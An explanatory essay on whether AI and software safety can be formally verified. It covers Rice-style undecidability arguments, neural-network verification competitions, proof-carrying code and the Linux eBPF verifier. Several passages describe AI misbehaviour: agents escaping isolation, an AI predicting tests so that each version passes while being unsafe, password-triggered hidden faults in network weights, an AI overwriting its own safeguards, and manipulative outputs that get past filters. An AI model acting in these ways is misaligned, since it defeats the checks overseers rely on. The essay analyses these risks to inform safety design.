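Being able to run programs does make it easier to find and exploit a security flaw. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* explains that many flaws would be hard to exploit for an attacker working blindly. An attacker who can run a program inside the target can calculate what to try next. This is a good reason to be careful about letting an AI run code. In 2026, developers reported that some of their agents had escaped their intended isolation, as in the attack on Hugging Face. An escape shows that a particular barrier had a gap. To find out whether a better barrier would have held, engineers have to examine that barrier, but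 they don't have to predict every program the agent might run behind it.

### Languages in which every program ends

Designers who wanted to take CSER's advice literally could write their AI in a total language, which is a programming language in which every program finishes. Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, described a simple language of this kind, and he developed the idea in *Total Functional Programming* (2004). The main restriction is on functions that call themselves. A function may do this only on a smaller part of its input, as in this definition of the factorial:

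```
factorial(0)     = 1
factorial(n + 1) = (n + 1) * factorial(n)
```

Each call uses a number one smaller than the last, so the calls must reach 0. The compiler checks the restriction by reading the program's text and rejects programs that break it. Every basic operation must also give a result, so Turner lets 0 divided by 0 equal 0.

Proofs are simpler in such a language. Turner points out that in an ordinary language we can't even assume that e − e = 0, because the computation of e might never end.

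The price is that some programs that always finish can't be written in the language, including its own interpreter. Conor McBride explained why in a 2003 mailing-list message, *on termination*, with an argument that goes roughly as follows. Number all the programs, and suppose that the language could express a function run(p, n), which gives the result of program number p on input n. We could then also write:

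twist(n) = run(n, n) + 1

Since twist is a program in the language, it has some number t. Then twist(t) = run(t, t) + 1 = twist(t) + 1, which is impossible if twist(t) finishes. Every program in a total language finishes, so nobody can write run in that language. An ordinary language avoids the contradiction because twist(t) can run forever.

A reader commenting on a post by Andrej (2016) warned that results of this kind depend on assumptions that people often leave unstated. One assumption here is that the numbers assigned to programs are ordinary data, which any program can take as input.

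Turner thinks programmers could accept this loss. They can write the interpreter in a more powerful total language, and nothing in the theory prevents them from writing a *compiler* for the language in the language itself, which he considers far more important in practice. He estimates that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already satisfy the restriction. The sorting method Quicksort does not, but Treesort does, and it makes exactly the same comparisons. Other algorithms, such as Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, are awkward to express. A cruder solution works whenever we can calculate an upper limit on how many steps an algorithm needs. We give the program an extra number set to that limit and have the program count down as it runs.

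An operating system is supposed to keep running, so it seems impossible to write one in such a language. Turner therefore allows endless streams of output, provided each item arrives after a finite time. The drug pump's controller could then keep answering requests forever, as long as it never got stuck on one.

Total languages give up even less than this suggests. McBride's *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* shows how to describe any Turing machine in a total language and run it on a limited supply of "petrol", with each step using one unit. If the machine halts before the petrol runs out, the program returns its result. Otherwise it reports that it has no answer, and the user can add more petrol and try again as often as she likes. An AI built this way could try out any program, but someone else would control how many steps it could run.

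However, a program that always finishes can still do something terrible first. A total language, in which every program finishes, also doesn't make a general safety checker possible. HaltMiscompile, the compiler with a step limit, always finishes, and a programmer could write something like it in Turner's language, but no algorithm can decide for every T and I whether it compiles correctly. Preventing an AI from running forever removes one problem, but its designers still have to prove anything else they want to know about it.

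### The theorem about self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita worries about what happens to a verified AI after it rewrites itself. He represents the rewriting by an update rule, an algorithm that takes the text of any program and returns the text of its successor. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a sequence of programs, each replacing the one before.

His theorem has three conditions. Programs that compute the same thing must have successors that compute the same thing. A program that never outputs anything must count as unsafe, both before and after an update. The update rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He proves that under these conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged.

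The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property. A program is called steady if the update doesn't change whether it is safe. By the first condition, whether a program is steady depends only on what it computes, so steadiness is a semantic property. It is also nontrivial, because the program that never outputs anything is steady and the safe program that the update makes unsafe is not. Steadiness is therefore undecidable.

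*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reaches a similar result. It uses programs whose behaviour depends on their own text to argue that no universal certifier can judge every proposed change to an AI. It concludes that better measures of improvement can't close this gap, but restrictions can, such as accepting only a finite number of proposals or limiting how long each evaluation runs.

Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger conclusion from his theorem. He says an algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe "only if the trace is eventually static", meaning that the system eventually stops changing what it computes. He also holds that such a system is no longer general, so a lasting guarantee would be possible only for narrow AI.

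### A system that changes forever and stays safe

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem is about all programs and the conclusion is about each one. A small counterexample, which does not come from the literature, shows the gap. Let "safe" mean that a program finishes on every input and never outputs 3. Let the update change the program's outputs like this:

| Output before the update | Output after the update |
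|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 |
| Anything else | The same |

All three conditions hold. The successor's outputs depend only on the original program's outputs. A program that never outputs anything is unsafe, because it never finishes, and its successor never finishes either. A program that always outputs 2 is safe, but its successor always outputs 3.

The theorem therefore applies, and the undecidability comes from the halting problem. For example, a program might receive a number n, run a Turing machine T for n steps, and output 2 if T has halted and 0 if it hasn't. This program is safe before the update. Afterwards it will output 3 wherever it used to output 2, so it stays safe if and only if T never halts.

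But now start with a program that always outputs 0. After one update it always outputs 1, after two it always outputs 0 again, and so on forever. It never becomes static, since every update changes every output. We can still prove by induction that it will always be safe:

1. At the start, the program always outputs 0.
2. If a version always outputs 0, the next always outputs 1. If a version always outputs 1, the next always outputs 0.
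3. So every version always outputs 0 or always outputs 1. Either way, it finishes on every input and never outputs 3.

Gumbau Mezquita says that a chain of certificates for separate moments "never composes into a single certificate of persistence", but here a three-line proof covers every moment at once.

He also infers that no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next update. This is true of the counterexample, as the program that runs T shows, but false of one of his own examples. There, "safe" means finishing on every input, and the update removes the program's results for every input except 0. This update makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct.

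### Whether the counterexample is too simple

A program that alternates between 0 and 1 is hardly a general intelligence, as a defender could object, but the theorem contains no condition about intelligence, so it gives no reason why a more capable system would be different. We can also make the example less trivial.

Suppose an AI can rewrite nearly all of its code in any way, but two small parts stay fixed. One stops the computation after a set number of steps and outputs 0 if there is no result yet. The other replaces any output of 3 with 0. The AI could keep changing in ways nobody foresaw, and every version would still finish and never output 3. The theorem does not apply to this AI, because no permitted update turns a safe version into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting the updates can avoid his theorem by "sacrificing some self-improvement capacity". The AI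 here could not remove its own safeguards, which is presumably no loss to its designers, but it also could not run computations longer than the limit, and they might want it to.

The safeguards do have to stay in place. An AI that can write to its own code might overwrite them unless they are in memory it can't alter, and a rowhammer attack might change even that memory. A deeper difficulty is that "never output 3" is a very simple rule. A filter good enough for a weak chatbot might approve answers from a stronger version that manipulate people in ways its designers had not thought of. If the filter stayed fixed, the proof would still hold, but the filter would not protect people from those answers.

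A system can also stop changing without becoming narrow. A universal machine has a fixed table of moves, so the function it computes never changes, yet it can run any program, including each version of a self-modifying AI in turn. We can describe the same AI as a program that rewrites itself or as a fixed program that edits its own data. Under the second description, a proof that covers every input also covers every version. Klein's proof about seL4 is similar in form, because it covers whatever programs the kernel runs, including programs that rewrite themselves.

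### Supervisors and growing test suites

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first as it changes only moves the problem. If the supervisor is weaker than the AI, it can inspect only part of the AI's behaviour, and some update could do damage outside that part. If it is strong enough to inspect everything, it is itself a general AI and needs its own supervisor. He concludes that however many supervisors people add, nobody will have certified the last one.

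The first half of this argument assumes that a weak supervisor can only watch what the AI does on a limited set of inputs. But a supervisor can also check a proof about the AI's code. The Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro mention is far simpler than any AI, yet in finite time it can check a proof that covers infinitely many inputs. It also does not have to rewrite itself, so the chain of supervisors can stop there. The AI would have to come with a proof, though, and nobody knows how to write one for most requirements that people care about.

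The argument is much more convincing about supervisors that rely on tests. Gumbau Mezquita describes a sequence of programs, numbered from 0, in which version t behaves correctly on inputs 0 to t and misbehaves on every later input. If developers test each version t on inputs 0 to t before they allow the next update, every version passes all its tests but would fail on the next input. He does not claim that such a sequence is likely to arise by accident, but an AI that could predict the next round of tests might produce something like it on purpose. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help if the AI could predict those too.

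## Whether the replies cover trained neural networks

The designers of CompCert and seL4 could choose code they knew how to reason about. Nobody writes a neural network this way. Developers choose an architecture, which fixes what arithmetic the network does and in what order. A training algorithm then adjusts thousands or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network's outputs score well on examples.

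A sceptic can therefore grant all the earlier replies and still deny that they help with AI as companies build it. On this view, a trained network is a set of uninterpreted numbers, and so in effect an arbitrary program. The sceptic takes Rice's theorem to mean that nobody can prove anything interesting about an arbitrary program, and concludes that it is hopeless to train an AI first and prove it safe afterwards. People could verify an AI only if they had built it with a proof in mind from the start.

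This is partly true. Training measures how often a network is right on examples, not whether it must be right on every input. The finished network also has no comments, no invariants and no obvious division into parts with known functions. Anyone who wants to prove something about it has to find its structure first, as people did to work out which five-state busy beaver machines halt.

The mistake, as in Yampolskiy's argument about arbitrary AIs, is to treat one program as if it were all programs. Training doesn't draw from all programs either, so the mistake remains if the sceptic answers that developers train many networks and need a method for whatever comes out. Every network that a given training run could produce has the same architecture, so it does the same limited amount of arithmetic with different weights. None of them can run an arbitrary Turing machine until it halts, which the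 proof of Rice's theorem requires. Developers can also change the training to make a proof easier.

### What is decidable about a network

In a feed-forward network, data passes through a series of layers once, from input to output, so the network always finishes. If its inputs and weights have a fixed number of bits, the earlier argument about finite computers applies, so a safety checker for all networks of a given architecture exists, but it would be just as impractical.

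Each call a chatbot makes to a transformer is finite in the same way. The transformer reads a limited stretch of text, its context window, and gives probabilities for the next word or part of a word.

Theorists have proved that some transformers can simulate any Turing machine, but these proofs assume resources that no real computer has, such as unlimited numerical precision or unlimited room for intermediate steps. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that nobody can formally certify alignment over open-ended inputs, but accepts that language models in use are not Turing-complete in the sense that Rice's theorem requires, because they have fixed context windows and limited precision.

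### A proof about two neurons

A small example shows how to prove something about a network without trying every input. Let the inputs x and y be any numbers from 0 to 1, and let the network have two hidden neurons:

```
h1 = max(0, x - y)
h2 = max(0, y - x)
output = h1 + h2
```

Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose we want to prove that the output of one such network never exceeds 1.

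The quickest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for each neuron in turn. Since x − y is between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 are each between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is true but looser than the one we wanted. The method is sound, but it is not complete, because it allows for h1 and h2 both being 1 at once, which can't happen.

We can do better by splitting the problem into two cases:

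1. If x is at least y, then h2 is 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1.
2. If x is less than y, then h1 is 0 and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1.

So the output never exceeds 1. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, and we didn't have to run the network on any of them.

The same approach works for larger ReLU networks. Once we know which neurons output 0, the rest of the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly find its largest value. But n neurons may give 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Practical tools split a case only when the simple bounds fail, and they can often rule out a huge number of cases at once.

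No method is likely to be fast for every network. In 2017 Guy Katz and his colleagues proved that determining whether any input in a given range makes a ReLU network break a linear rule is NP-complete. To see why, we can write a logic formula as a network. For the condition "a or b", a neuron that computes max(0, 1 − a − b) outputs 1 if a and b are both 0, and 0 if either is 1. With one such neuron for every condition, the neurons' total is 0 exactly when the whole formula is true. A few more neurons can detect inputs other than 0 and 1. Finding an input that makes the total 0 therefore solves the satisfiability problem. As with the circuits discussed earlier, this result is only about the hardest cases.

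### What tools have proved about real networks

A yearly competition, VNN-COMP, tests these methods. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 sets of tasks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported that eleven teams entered and the main track grew to 24 sets.

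The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), reporting proofs for 1,982 and violations for 1,182. The table shows its results on six of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
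| Estimates of how long aircraft parts will last | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image generators that place a vehicle at a given distance | 500,000–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Larger image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The 45 collision-avoidance networks known as ACAS Xu show how much verification tools have improved. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. When researchers first tried to verify them, some tasks took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 tasks, with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

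The success rate is weak evidence about networks in general, because the people who proposed the tasks sometimes removed easy ones and rarely included networks far beyond what the tools could handle. Parameter count alone is also a poor measure of difficulty. The image generators are large, but only five of their inputs vary, while a classifier may have thousands of pixel values that can all change at once.

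The tasks also vary in how much a proof would establish. For an image classifier, a proof would usually show that small changes to the pixels of one picture won't change the label, but not what the network will do with other pictures. The proofs about control systems establish more, because they cover every state within fixed limits.

The tools also need checking. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on the reported input, but a user who is told "proved" has to trust the tool. The judges usually don't know the right answer, so they may miss a false claim of proof unless another tool finds a violation. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect or unsupported result from the winner, 94 from the tool in fourth place and 955 from an unfinished newcomer with a late bug. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. This would be especially useful for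 the runner-up, vibecheck, which its makers created over two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers from vibecheck, but an AI wrote the verifier, a task Tegmark and Omohundro would leave to people.

Rounding is also a problem, because many of the tools assume that a network computes with exact numbers, while real computers round them. For an input very close to the limit, the network can break a rule on one machine and obey it on another.

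### Training networks to make proofs easier

Developers can make verification part of training. In certified training, the algorithm computes the network's error on each picture and an upper limit on its error across all slightly altered versions of that picture, then adjusts the weights to reduce both. The trained network tends to have weights for which the simple bounds are good enough to verify it.

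Certified training lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten classes and gets 83.5% of them right. Networks without certified training can get well over 90% right. For 66% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the classifier would still be right if every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changed by up to 2. Similar networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8 got fewer than 58% of the pictures right, and the tool could certify only about 35%.

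A wider version of the first network was right more often, about 85.4% of the time, but the certified share fell to 60.3%. The wider network may have been just as robust but harder to prove robust. Out of 10,000 pictures, the number certified fell by 576, while the number on which the tool ran out of time rose by 775.

Training can also find an invariant. In the control tasks, one network serves as a safety certificate by marking a region of the machine's possible states as safe. The verifier has to show that this region contains no forbidden state and that the controller never takes the machine out of it. This is the same kind of proof as for the drug pump, except that no person had to devise the invariant. If the verifier is sound, a badly chosen region does no harm because the proof fails, as it did for six of the 12 tasks.

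At most six numbers describe the state of each of these machines, and the proof relies on a model of how the machine moves. In a related set of tasks about a drone, that model is a small network trained to imitate the drone. A proof that the controller keeps the simulated drone stable is useful only to the extent that the network imitates the real drone accurately.

### Proved wrappers around unproved networks

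Often the designers don't need a proof about the network, because they can put the network behind a filter that has been proved correct, like the drug pump's controller. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar method called shielding, in which a simple monitor surrounds the AI and restricts what it can do. He objects that the AI loses any option that the monitor's language cannot express. That loss may be acceptable when the permitted actions include everything the AI needs for its job.

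A wrapper is harder to build when the rule is about language. One set of tasks in VNN-COMP uses two classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, one for users asking whether they are talking to a machine and the other for medical questions. The people who proposed the tasks suggest that verified classifiers like these could screen inputs for larger systems.

Sentence-BERT, a much larger model than the classifiers, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifiers receive a 30-dimensional version of that list. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points, and used the tools to try to prove that the classifier would give the right answer everywhere in the box. Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but the box might leave out rewordings that nobody generated or include sentences with a different meaning.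 Whether either happens depends on Sentence-BERT, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Agarwal's two barriers

Agarwal argues that there are two independent barriers to certifying alignment. The first is that no checker can be sound, complete and fast for every network. This follows from the result of Katz and his colleagues, assuming that satisfiability has no fast algorithm. The second is supposed to be about information. A fast checker can examine only finitely many inputs, and some misaligned system will behave just like an aligned one on all of them. So even with unlimited computing power, a checker limited to finitely many inputs would have to reject some aligned systems or certify some misaligned ones.

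Agarwal illustrates the second barrier with a family of simple systems. Each has a threshold θ between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if its input is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers. A checker that tested only the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 would get the same outputs from both, although only the first is aligned.

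But by Agarwal's own definition, the checker receives the system as its input, so it can read θ, compare it with 0.05 and answer correctly every time. The second barrier applies only to checkers that can see nothing but the system's outputs. For the same reason, the two barriers aren't as independent as Agarwal claims. If satisfiability did have a fast algorithm, a checker could use it to determine from a ReLU network's weights whether the network obeys a linear rule, without sampling its outputs.

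To confirm the argument, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Interval bound propagation could certify up to 49% of that square of inputs, but it failed on sections that covered 64% or more. This result also shows the argument's weakness, because even the 49% includes infinitely many inputs, so a fast checker is evidently not limited to the inputs it has tried.

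The failure on the larger sections resembles the bound of 2 for our two-neuron network. Each hidden neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines can cut a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner. A laptop could evaluate the network at every corner in moments, which would show whether it obeys the rule.

The first barrier remains, and Agarwal's practical advice is good. Anyone who makes a safety claim should say whether it gives up soundness, completeness or speed, and which inputs it covers. For example, OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content was based on a particular set of requests. The claim could be accurate without showing how GPT-4 would respond to other requests.

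### Tests that an unsafe system can pass

Gumbau Mezquita generalises his example of growing test suites to any checker that looks at a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs at each stage and approves the system if that behaviour is correct. He proves that if the sets are known in advance, some system will pass every stage despite being unsafe at each one.

The theorem is correct, but he then claims that every checker that finishes in finite time has this limitation. The two-neuron proof is a counterexample because it uses the weights instead of a sample of the network's behaviour.

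For checkers that do rely on tests, the theorem identifies a real danger. Choosing the tests at random after the system is finished helps only if the bad behaviour is common enough. A system that misbehaves on 1% of inputs has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing a thousand random tests. But if it misbehaves only when a message contains a particular ten-digit password, a thousand random messages will almost certainly fail to trigger the misbehaviour.

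Someone reading an ordinary program might notice the line that checks for the password, but in a large network the same check could be spread over thousands of weights, and perhaps nobody would recognise it. Being able to read a system as well as test it therefore helps less with the largest models than it does in theory. Developers can read every weight, but they still rely mainly on tests because they don't understand what most of the weights do. Gumbau Mezquita himself says that whether a particular system has such a hidden fault is an empirical question, which his theorem can't settle.

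### From small networks to the largest models

Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. In 2024 Jason Gross and his colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, then proved lower limits on their accuracy. The obvious proof is to try every input, but four numbers from 0 to 63 can be combined in nearly 17 million ways. The researchers avoided most of this work by analysing how the weights compared the numbers. Their shorter proofs usually guaranteed a lower accuracy, partly because the weights contained small irregularities with no discernible pattern, and a short proof had to allow for these adding up in the worst possible way.

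These transformers did a task that a programmer could code in one line. The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP do something more useful, but they have only about 70,000 parameters each and classify roughly 60% of their test images correctly. The people who proposed them kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, because transformers are hard to verify. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many.

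Better methods may narrow this gap, as they did for ACAS Xu. But a verifier also needs a property to prove, and the properties in the competition are mostly easy to write down, such as a rule that no colour value changes by more than 2. Even this rule only approximates what people want, since they would also expect a classifier to cope with a slightly rotated picture. There is no comparable rule for harmful advice, so the researchers who worked on medical questions had to make do with boxes around rewordings.

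Developers of ordinary software also struggle with scale and missing specifications, but that doesn't make trained networks any easier to verify. Leroy wrote his compiler himself and knew what it was supposed to do. Someone trying to prove a large language model safe would be working with billions of weights that nobody chose individually, and would first have to decide what to prove.

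## Running only what has been proved safe

Developers could adopt a conservative admission policy, running only programs that a sound checker has certified as safe and refusing all others, including some safe ones. The containment proof doesn't apply to this policy, because Alfonseca and colleagues required a controller that also allows every harmless run.

HaltHarm shows why dropping that requirement removes the contradiction. Suppose for simplicity that the instruction HarmHumans() is the only way to hurt anyone, and that a controller refuses every program whose text contains it. The controller then refuses HaltHarm for every T and I. If T halts, the refusal prevents harm, and if T runs forever, the refusal stops a harmless run. Because the controller refuses in both cases, nobody can use it to find out whether T halts.

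As with any sound checker, the policy's value depends on how much useful work it blocks. Programmers have worked under such policies for decades, so we have some evidence of how much that is.

### Code in a checkable form

Java compilers translate programs into bytecode, which other computers can download and run. The bytecode may come from a stranger, so the receiving computer checks it before running it. It works out the type of every value, such as a number or a piece of text, and refuses code that might treat a value of one type as another.

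Suppose a program stores a number if some condition is true and a piece of text if it is false, then does arithmetic on whatever it stored. If the condition is always true, the program is safe. The check still rejects the program, because it allows for both outcomes. It doesn't determine whether the condition is always true, since that could require solving the halting problem.

WebAssembly, a format in which web browsers run compiled programs, has a similar check. The check doesn't prove that a program stays within its own memory, so the browser stops the program if it tries to reach outside.

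Programmers rarely notice these refusals, because their compilers normally produce code that passes. But the guarantee is limited, since code that passes can still run forever or, if it has access to a user's photos, send them to a stranger.

### Programs that arrive with proofs

Proof-carrying code can establish more, because the supplier of a program does the hard part. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give the example of a kernel that keeps a table with an entry for each user. Each entry has a tag and some data. A user's program may read both, but it may change the data only if the tag is not 0. Installing a program takes four steps:

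1. The kernel's designers publish these rules in logical notation.
2. The supplier works backwards through her program and derives a condition that must be true for it to obey the rules.
3. She proves the condition and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The kernel derives the condition again from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes it.

A program that changes the data without checking the tag gives the condition "the data is writable", which doesn't follow from the rules because the tag might be 0. A program that first reads the tag and stops if it is 0 gives the condition "if the tag is not 0, the data is writable", which is one of the rules, so the proof is trivial.

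The kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the program. Necula pointed out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that if somebody alters the code or the proof and the result still passes, the altered program is also safe.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. They generated all the proofs automatically, and the kernel checked each one in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran without further checks and were faster than filters made safe in other ways. However, these filters had no loops, which makes proofs much easier, and Necula and Lee acknowledge that nobody can fully automate the proofs in general.

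They also mention that a supplier who can't find a proof can add a check to the program itself, such as an instruction that stops it if a number gets too large, and then prove the modified program safe. A policy can therefore rule out one program but allow another that does the same task slightly more slowly.

### The verifier in the Linux kernel

The drawbacks of refusing to run programs that haven't been proved safe are easiest to see in eBPF, which lets people run their own programs inside the Linux kernel. Companies use it for networking, security and monitoring. A faulty program could crash the whole machine, so a verifier checks each one before the kernel loads it.

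The eBPF verifier follows the paths a program could take and records limits on every value along the way. It refuses the program if some path might misuse memory or never end. It also refuses programs that are too large to analyse. According to *SafeBPF* (2024), the maximum is 4,096 instructions for unprivileged programs and a million for privileged ones.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program has 800 bytes of space. It writes a first record of at most 800 bytes, stores its length, n, and then writes a second record of at most 800 − n bytes right after it. The second record can't go past byte 800, because n + (800 − n) = 800.

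But the verifier tracks the two quantities separately. The starting point n is between 0 and 800, and so is the maximum length 800 − n. Adding the two ranges gives an end point anywhere up to 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program. Interval bound propagation failed in the same way on the two-neuron network, when it allowed for both neurons outputting 1 at once.

A more precise analysis could accept the program, but it would make the kernel slower and more complicated. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed using proof-carrying code instead. When the verifier can't establish a condition, it sends the condition to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which searches for a proof. A checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel then checks the proof. The largest proofs were 8.4 megabytes and took about three seconds to check.

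With this addition the kernel could accept 403 (79%) of 512 programs that it had previously refused. The programs were not all independent. Sun later explained that he had removed files that the verifier analysed in the same way from an initial set of 1,588, but that some of the remaining 512 were compiled from the same source code with different settings.

### Counting the wrong refusals

In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 verifier rejections from online questions, bug reports, code fixes and the kernel's tests. In 191 cases (81%), the program had a bug. In the other 44 (19%), the source code was correct, and the fix was in the compiler in 18 cases, the computer's set-up in 14 and the verifier in 12.

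The 19% is a share of the verifier's refusals, not of correct programs. To work out what share of correct programs it refuses, we would also need to know how many programs it accepted. Developers are also probably more likely to report a refusal that puzzles them than one caused by an obvious mistake.

In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked at what developers do when the verifier wrongly refuses a safe program. They found 72 changes in popular eBPF projects made to get such programs accepted. The most common remedy, in 27 cases, was to split a program into smaller ones or simplify it. The developers of BMC, which speeds up a widely used caching system, needed only two programs in principle but had to write seven. They also had to limit the size of the data BMC could handle, so in this case the refusals also left users with a less capable program.

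Jia and colleagues blame a gap between programming languages and the verifier. A program can satisfy every rule of the language and its compiler, and the kernel's verifier can still reject it with an error message about low-level instructions the programmer never wrote. This may explain why eBPF developers complain about rejections so much more than Java programmers do.

A wrong refusal can also do harm. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, describe an incident in which valid networking programs failed the check when a machine restarted, and a whole cluster of machines lost its connections. They trace such failures to the verifier exploring paths that can never occur. For example, it might work out from a number's bits that the number must be 15, but still explore what happens if it is 10 or less.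 They devised a test that detects these contradictions and drops the path, which slowed the verifier by only 1.48% on average. Part of their work is already in Linux.

Refusing everything is therefore safe only where doing nothing is safe, which is not the case for an autopilot about to land or a cluster that needs its network.

### When the checker is wrong

These policies also depend on the checker being sound in practice. While trying to formalise Sun's proof checker, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. The checker didn't check some steps of a proof, so it accepted whatever conclusion the supplier had written down. Cai and colleagues showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program into the kernel.

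They then wrote a replacement, Keel, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a supplier's proof only if the condition is true. In their tests, Keel rejected the forgeries and accepted every genuine proof that Sun's checker had accepted, plus 16 more. It was also about 1.3 times as fast. Users still have to trust the compiler and the part of the kernel that formulates the condition.

The main eBPF verifier is much larger than a proof checker. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that developers change the verifier with every release and that a logical error in it can let a malicious program through. According to Jia and colleagues, eBPF's developers no longer try to support programs from unprivileged users. In practice the verifier protects the kernel from the mistakes of people who already have full control of the machine, not from attackers. This is a discouraging precedent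 for using a similar verifier on code from an AI that might be hostile.

### Stopping a program instead of predicting it

The eBPF verifier has to prove in advance that a program will finish. An execution budget makes this proof unnecessary, because every program stops when its budget runs out, if not before. Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly run programs and record the results, charges for every instruction in a unit called gas. Whoever starts a program sets a limit on the gas it may use. If the gas runs out, the network stops the program and discards its changes, but still charges the fee.

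Jia and colleagues use the same idea in Rex, their alternative to the eBPF verifier. Programmers write in a safe subset of the language Rust, whose compiler checks how they use types and memory. A timer stops any program that runs too long, and Rex then releases the resources it was using. This design avoids many wrong refusals, but users have to trust the Rust compiler.

A budget can still cut off a useful program that needed a little more time. As with total languages, a program can also do harm before it stops. Ethereum can discard an unfinished program's changes because they are entries in its own records, but an AI can't take back an email or a dose of a drug.

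### Proofs for updates and actions

A company could apply a conservative admission policy to AI by requiring a proof about the whole system before switching it on. It would currently have to refuse all of the largest models, at least for any specification as broad as "do no harm".

The company could also require a proof for each update. Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that halts after every self-modification until a checker certifies the new version, so that no uncertified version acts in the world. He objects that waiting doesn't get around his theorem about updates, but the company doesn't have to predict which updates will preserve safety. If an update arrives without a proof, the company can keep the old version in service. Requiring proofs does delay improvements, including urgent repairs.

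The company could instead let an unverified AI propose actions and carry out only those that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this would block legitimate, safe actions whose proofs were too long for the checker to accept.

He is right about this, but it creates extra work rather than making the task impossible. Suppose an AI manages a company's files and may delete a file only if it proves that a copy exists elsewhere. It tries to delete an old report whose contents could be reconstructed from a dozen other documents. The deletion is safe, but the proof would be extremely long, so the checker refuses it. The AI could instead copy the report and then delete the original, which needs only a very short proof. Like Necula and Lee's supplier, it would complete the task with a little extra work.

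Other tasks may have no such alternative, or no time to look for one. Small refusal rates also add up. If a task takes 50 actions, and the checker has an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing each one, about 40% of such tasks will have at least one wrong refusal.

An AI might get better at repairing programs that a checker refuses. Zheng and colleagues gave language models 75 faulty eBPF programs to repair. One model, Qwen3.6 27B, repaired 22 of them at the first attempt when given the verifier's own error messages, and 38 when the messages also showed where the program had lost the proof it needed. But a developer who lets an AI keep revising a program until it passes needs a checker more like Keel, because the AI can also keep looking for bugs like the 13 in Sun's checker.

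### Rivals and persuasion

A more serious objection is that a policy protects people only from the systems it covers. Competitors may run AIs without any proof, and if the proofs make a product slower or less capable, customers may prefer the competitors' version.

Linux has this problem on a small scale. Besides eBPF programs, it accepts kernel modules, which can do almost anything and need no proof. If the verifier rejects an administrator's program, the administrator can write a module instead. The kernel's developers could remove that option, but nobody controls what runs on all the world's computers. A government could require proofs by law, but it would have to enforce the law against companies and other countries with strong reasons to ignore it.

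This is a good objection to relying on the policy to prevent a global catastrophe, but a much weaker one to using the policy in a hospital or a power station, where the owner controls what runs.

The other serious objection is that an AI can do harm through advice or persuasion. The rules in all these examples are about memory, types, running time or files, and nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for manipulation.

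A sound checker that had to rule out such harm would refuse nearly everything a chatbot writes. A company could have the checker enforce a simpler rule, such as a ban on certain words, but a persuasive lie doesn't need any particular words. The company could instead accept only outputs that a machine can check, such as mathematical proofs or code that meets a specification. This would leave plenty of useful work but rule out most of what people now use chatbots for.

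### What to measure

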